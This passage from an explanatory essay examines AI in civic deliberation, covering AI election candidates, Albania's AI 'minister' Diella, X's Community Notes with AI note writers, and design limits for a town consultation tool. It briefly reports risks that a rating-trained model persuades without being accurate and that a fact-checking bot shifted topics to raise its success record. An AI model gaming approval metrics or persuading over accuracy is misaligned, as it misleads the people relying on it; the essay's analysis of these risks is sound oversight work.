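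These rules cover more of the process than point 8(b) does, because they aren't limited to elections and also cover some unintended harm, but they are vaguer. An agent that votes on a carer's behalf could erode civic participation or extend it, depending on whether she would otherwise have voted. A model given 2,000 comments to summarise usually has no information about whether councillors will read anything else. The company can change its rules at any time, and residents have no obvious way to enforce them. A council that wants the rules to bind the company would have to put them in the contract.

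### AI candidates and Albania's AI minister

In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. OpenAI shut down the chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning, but Miller stayed on the ballot and received 327 votes out of about 11,000. In Britain's general election that year, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve". He used a chatbot to discuss policy with voters and promised to vote in Parliament as local people directed. He received 179 votes.

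Neither chatbot was legally a candidate. If Miller or Endacott had won, he would have held the office and answered for its decisions. Each had promised to defer to his chatbot, but he would have been legally free to ignore it.

Albania went further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on the online portal for public services, and the Albanian Government counted 972,000 interactions by September. Pérez (2026) reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the national information agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Rama said Diella would oversee all public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

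Diella's legal position was much weaker than its title suggested. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, so Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* describes the appointment as symbolic. The Tirana Times reported that the president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, which meets UNESCO's demand for an identifiable person. But DW reported that the government had offered no details about the system's training data, code or human supervision. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether Diella decides anything about a tender, or whether Rama could explain a decision if it did.

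The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, has since sued the government over the appointment. She had agreed to appear as the portal's assistant but not as a minister, and is seeking €1 million. A Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case proceed, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

By September 2026 the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported. The investigation weakens the main argument for the appointment, that software can't take bribes, because the people who build and run the software still can, though it doesn't show that Diella favoured any bidder. Eight days after that report, Rama defended Diella at the United Nations General Assembly, saying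 that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

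## How can the limits be built into a system?

Albania gave the AI system Diella a minister's title without explaining how people would supervise it. Before a town switches on a new consultation tool, it can write down what the tool may do. But a written limit helps only if someone can tell when the tool has exceeded it, and most published principles are too general for that.

### From principles to tests

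Enríquez and colleagues propose four principles for AI in deliberation. A tool should preserve people's agency, so it may inform their choices but must not make those choices for them, hide options or push them towards a conclusion. It should encourage mutual respect, for example by flagging insults, without suppressing real disagreement. It should give everyone an equal opportunity to contribute and be heard, and it should augment active citizenship, not replace it. Enríquez and colleagues consider these principles necessary and sufficient, and treat transparency, accountability and safety as ways of serving them.

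They also recommend that people validate what AI generates, choose from several options, be free to work without AI, and have a way to flag misrepresentation. Designers should even add some friction, so that accepting the software's conclusion isn't the easiest option.

Few people would object to any of this, and a supplier could claim to comply with all of it. Suppose a tool suggests three plans for the main street. The supplier can say the tool preserves agency because residents may ignore the plans, while a critic can say it pushes residents towards those three. "Human validation" is just as vague, because it doesn't specify who validates, how much they must read, or what happens if they refuse.

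A testable requirement specifies an act, who may perform it, and something an outsider could observe if someone broke the rule. For example, "The tool should augment participation" could become "No AI-written statement reaches the council unless at least 20 residents have endorsed it". An auditor can then pick statements at random and ask to see the endorsements.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes a public deliberation in which AI could only facilitate. In 2024 Taiwan texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online adverts that used deepfakes, then convened 447 people in tables of ten. A participant had to convince the other nine people at the table before an idea went any further. Anyone at the table could see whether the organisers kept to these rules. The drawback, which they could also see, was that one person could block an idea that everyone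 else liked.

### Community Notes: AI writes and people rate

The most useful limit is probably to separate permissions, so that software that drafts a proposal cannot also rate or adopt it. Otherwise one faulty model could write a plan for the street, predict that residents would like it, and report it as their choice. The social media platform X has separated permissions in its Community Notes system since September 2025. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. AI may also write notes, which are labeled as AI-written, but only people may rate them.

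Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the rule that determines which notes appear:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's slant is fₙ, so their product is large when the note suits the rater's side. The software estimates all of these from past ratings. Any support they don't explain goes into iₙ, the note's helpfulness score, and the note appears if that score is high enough.

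Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, μ is 0.5, every rater is equally generous, and viewpoints are either +1 or −1. One note gets 90 ratings from the +1 side, all helpful, and 10 from the −1 side, all unhelpful. A slant of 0.5 explains every rating, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the note scores 0 despite 90% support. If 70% of each side rates another note helpful, slant can't explain the equal support, so that note scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and ranks higher.

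Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, argue that people trust a note because of who evaluated it, so AI can do the research and writing while a varied group of people still makes the decision. They also warn that a model trained to earn high ratings might learn to persuade people without being accurate. Too many notes could spread raters too thin, human writers might lose interest, and the notes might converge on one bland style. Their remedies include having one AI attack a note while another defends it, and grouping near-identical notes so that raters see only a few different ones. Both remedies would give AI more influence over what raters see.

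R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 AI-written notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of these, compared with 8.9% of human notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a single system, the Community Writer, proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those on display.

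These comparisons don't separate how well a note is written from how well its writer chose the post. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X displayed the AI notes less often (13% against 18%), but the AI notes usually arrived later, and the algorithm pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

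### What the human raters don't control

Raters had too much to do before AI arrived, and AI notes seem to have added less to their work than Li and colleagues feared. R Street Institute found 79.5% of human notes and 71.5% of AI notes still waiting for more ratings. The Community Writer used only 22% of all ratings in June because its designers built it to need few ratings. It drafted notes on 76,787 posts from its largest list of candidates and submitted notes on 8,981. It then checks the ratings every minute and deletes any note it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings, although a note needs about ten to appear.

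People therefore decide which notes appear, but software largely determines which AI notes they can judge. This is defensible on X, since human writers may also withdraw their notes and few people lose anything when a weak draft disappears. It would be dangerous in a town, because a program that deleted every comment it expected most people to reject could remove a wheelchair user's objection before anyone considered it, and the council could still truthfully say that only people had voted.

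Persuasion is harder to rule out. The Community Writer uses a model trained on what raters previously found helpful, and another model picks its best draft by predicting what they will find helpful. This is close to the training that Li and colleagues warned about, and the results since then measure approval. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of sampled notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but X had not yet admitted AI writers. Raters do object to some AI notes. In about half of their "not helpful" ratings for these notes, they said the post didn't need one, for example because the AI had fact-checked a joke. They also credited Li and Bakker's AI notes with better sources and more neutral language. That praise may be deserved, but raters would also give it to a well-made misleading note. An outside auditor should therefore check the facts in a random sample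 of displayed notes, ignoring the ratings.

Separating permissions protects people less when one organisation controls nearly everything except the ratings. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported in May 2026 that eight AI accounts wrote half of all visible notes, and described the people behind them as hobbyists and researchers. But the Community Writer belongs to the company that runs Community Notes, which also designs the rating rule and sets the quotas for AI writers. The company does, however, hold its writer to the same conditions as competing writers, and it has published the code.

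X is also making the writing and rating of notes less separate. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* describes a feature in which AI drafts a note on request and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions. People who have helped write a note may judge it less critically.

The rating rule works worst on divisive subjects. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it identified about the 2026 midterm elections. Quotas add to the problem by tying the number of notes a writer may submit to their success rate. A writer with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes a bot that was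 built to correct election rumours but began writing about health to improve its record. Its notes on subjects such as body odour did well, but raters reacted badly to notes explaining that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer.

Two other studies found that the ratings can be unstable. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that displaying a note can polarise later ratings, and *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) traces some instability to a small group of very active raters. A town can avoid much of this instability by hiding results until a round closes and giving each resident one vote per statement.

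Requiring agreement between opposing sides is sensible for a note that appears under somebody else's post, but it would be a bad condition for letting a minority's objection reach a council, because the majority could suppress the objection by giving it low ratings.

### Ratification, disputes and a way back

Ratification means that no result takes effect until named people have voted for it. The software should be technically unable to issue a decision, and silence should count as refusal, so that a draft can't become policy just because nobody objected by a deadline. Officials can still evade the rule by combining many items in one motion or by approving everything without reading it. Each contested item therefore needs its own vote, and deliberately planted errors can show whether anyone is reading the drafts.

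A right to dispute protects people from being misdescribed only if they know how the tool has described them. Fulay and colleagues showed interviewees which excerpts from their transcripts others would see. The right would be of little use if a council sent each dispute back to the model that made the mistake, or answered after the vote, so a person should answer and the vote should wait. Opponents of a plan could also file hundreds of disputes to delay it. Letting people dispute only how the tool presents their own words, and giving the council five working days to reply, would reduce that risk.

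Minority statements need to be stored where the ranking software can't affect them. If they sit in the ranked list, a small change to the formula can push them off the page without anyone deciding to remove them. Even with separate storage, the council could bury them in an appendix, or campaigners could submit so many that nobody read them. It would help to print them in the main report, let each resident sign only one, and require a written reply to each. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Sifry and Maniam warn that online platforms can generate engagement without real influence unless institutions commit to acting on it.

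Requiring an AI tool to offer several options stops one recommendation from dominating the discussion, but a designer can meet the requirement with one serious plan and two absurd ones. A council can check for this by asking residents whether they could live with each option. If almost nobody could live with two of the three, residents had no real choice. Residents should write at least one option themselves, and another should be to leave things as they are.

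Logs should record every prompt, model version, discarded draft and human edit. This makes it harder for a mayor to rerun the software until it writes a summary she likes, but she could still do trial runs on another computer. To guard against that, the council can give an auditor its prompts and settings before any comments arrive, and the auditor can repeat the analysis independently. Open data also helps outsiders study a system. R Street Institute used Community Notes data to count the AI notes and follow what happened to them, though the data didn't reveal who ran the accounts.

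None of this will do much to limit the tool if the council can't manage without it, because the council then won't suspend it whatever the auditor finds. The council needs a tested process without AI that it can return to. Running one small consultation a year by hand would show whether staff still know how. Residents should also be able to avoid the tool, for example by filling in a paper form that a person reads.

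### A consultation with 1,000 residents

Suppose the town asks residents about closing the main street to cars, and 1,000 of them reply. These limits would apply at each stage.

| Stage | What AI may do | What it must show | What it must withhold | Who decides | Test for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Suggest wordings | Every wording it suggested | Forecasts of which wording favours which side | The council, with a residents' panel | Try two wordings on random groups and compare answers |
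| Collecting views | Translate, transcribe, ask about unclear answers | That it is AI, and how to reply without it | Other people's answers until the round closes | Each resident | Pose as residents with opposite views and compare its replies |
| Summarising | Group comments and draft headings | Number of comments and original words, with permission, under each heading | Names, and how small groups voted | Each resident for her own comment, an officer for the headings | Rerun it with the comments in a different order |
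| Discussing | Keep time and invite quiet people to speak | The prompts it uses | Predictions of how participants will vote | The participants | Skip some prompts at random and compare groups |
| Drafting options | Draft several plans | Who wrote each plan and who would lose from it | Its own favourite | The residents' panel picks a shortlist | Ask residents whether they could live with each plan |
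| Deciding | Find documents on request | The sources of anything it finds | Recommendations | Councillors, by recorded vote | Look for any decision without a recorded vote |
| Reviewing | Compare results with forecasts | Gaps in the data | Names of people who complain | The panel reports and the council responds | Survey people who use the street |

Of the 1,000 residents, 610 favour closure and 390 oppose it. The opponents include 60 disabled residents, who write that they couldn't reach the pharmacy or the surgery without a car. A proportional slate would need at least 17 statements to guarantee representation for a group that small.

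The software files the 60 residents' comments under "parking", along with 140 from people who want cheap parking. A councillor would learn only that 200 people had mentioned parking. Each resident then receives a message showing where her comment went, but most people ignore such messages. If residents correct the tool as rarely as Habermolt's users revised their agents' opinions, about five of the 60 would complain. That would be too few if the council rechecked a heading only after ten complaints, but with a threshold of three, an officer would have to reread all 200 comments and would find the other 55 that were misfiled.

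She creates a new heading, "can't reach the pharmacy or surgery without a car". Residents then vote on statements, and the software scores each one by multiplying its share of support among those who favour closure by its share among those who oppose it, roughly as Polis does. "No closure without disabled parking by the pharmacy" is supported by 40% of those who favour closure and 80% of those who oppose it, so it scores 0.32. A statement in favour of early deliveries is supported by 85% and 80%, so it scores 0.68. Ten statements with scores that high would push disabled parking off a top-ten list, even though 556 of the 1,000 residents support it.

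The minority statement doesn't depend on that list. Suppose the 60 start writing one and find that they disagree. Of these, 41 would accept closure if there were four disabled bays beside the pharmacy and permits to drive in. The other 19 want the street to stay open because they rely on taxis and on friends who wouldn't have permits. They submit two statements, and both appear in the report. The panel's shortlist now has full closure, closure with bays and permits, weekend closure, and no change. After reading the second statement, the panel extends the permits to taxis and visiting drivers, a change that hadn't appeared in any model's output.

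This design doesn't force the councillors to choose well. Suppose five of the nine still vote for full closure without any bays. They have to answer both statements in writing under their own names, so the 60 know whom to hold responsible and which reasons to attack. But the 60 still can't reach the pharmacy. A good procedure can ensure that a majority knows what it is doing to a minority, but to stop the majority, the 60 would need a legal right that a court can enforce, such as a right to reasonable access.

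Suppose the auditor reruns the summary with the comments in ten different orders, and four of the resulting summaries omit disabled access. The council would have to suspend the tool and read the comments by hand. At two minutes each, 1,000 comments would take about 33 hours, or roughly one officer's working week, so the council could realistically suspend the tool. The short reading time also raises the question of whether a town this size needed the tool. A ministry with 50,000 responses would need nearly 1,700 hours, and might be tempted to call the fault minor.

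### Who sets the limits?

The 60 comments in this example would have been lost if the threshold had been ten complaints instead of three. In a real system, that number might sit in a settings file that no councillor opens. Enríquez and colleagues discuss sceptics who argue that algorithms inevitably encode their creators' values and so introduce a new form of rule by technicians.

Community Notes gives these sceptics some support. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), X added "note not needed" to its rating categories in 2023, which let people reject a note without disputing its content. X publishes its code, but only the company can change the version that runs.

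Enríquez and colleagues reply that the real choice is between AI designed for good deliberation and AI designed for engagement. This may be true of social media, but a council can also work without AI by hiring a facilitator, booking the school hall and reading the letters. The sceptics' argument is limited too, because human organisers also make such choices, and rejecting AI would leave that power with them. The town still has to decide who may make these choices and how other people can reverse them.

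*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests that assemblies could state values in advance and later review whether institutions acted on them, leaving technical and urgent work to others. In the town, a panel chosen by lot could decide how many complaints should force a recheck and where minority statements appear in the report. Engineers would turn those decisions into settings, and the elected council would adopt them in a public vote, since it has to answer for them. The supplier shouldn't set the limits, because it earns more when the council uses the tool more, and officials shouldn't set them alone, because they may benefit from a favourable summary.

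Nobody should change the rules during a consultation, because each side can then work out which change would help it. Between consultations, the council could rerun the last set of comments under any proposed settings and publish how the results would have differed. The limits could lapse after two years unless the council renewed them. The panel should receive complaints about the tool in full, not the tool's summaries of them.

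Someone still has to design the panel and write its briefing, so the sceptics can raise the same objection, and no arrangement removes it completely. But more people can understand a lottery and a show of hands than a bridging formula, so they have a better chance of noticing if someone has rigged the process.

Revising a limit can also weaken the protection it gives. Suppose the panel learns after a year that residents submitted 40 minority statements on one plan and councillors only skimmed them. Raising the threshold from three signatures to 20 would give councillors less to read, but it would also make it harder for the smallest groups to submit statements. Before voting on the change, the panel should hear from people who have used the lower threshold, and it could first try limiting each statement to 100 words.
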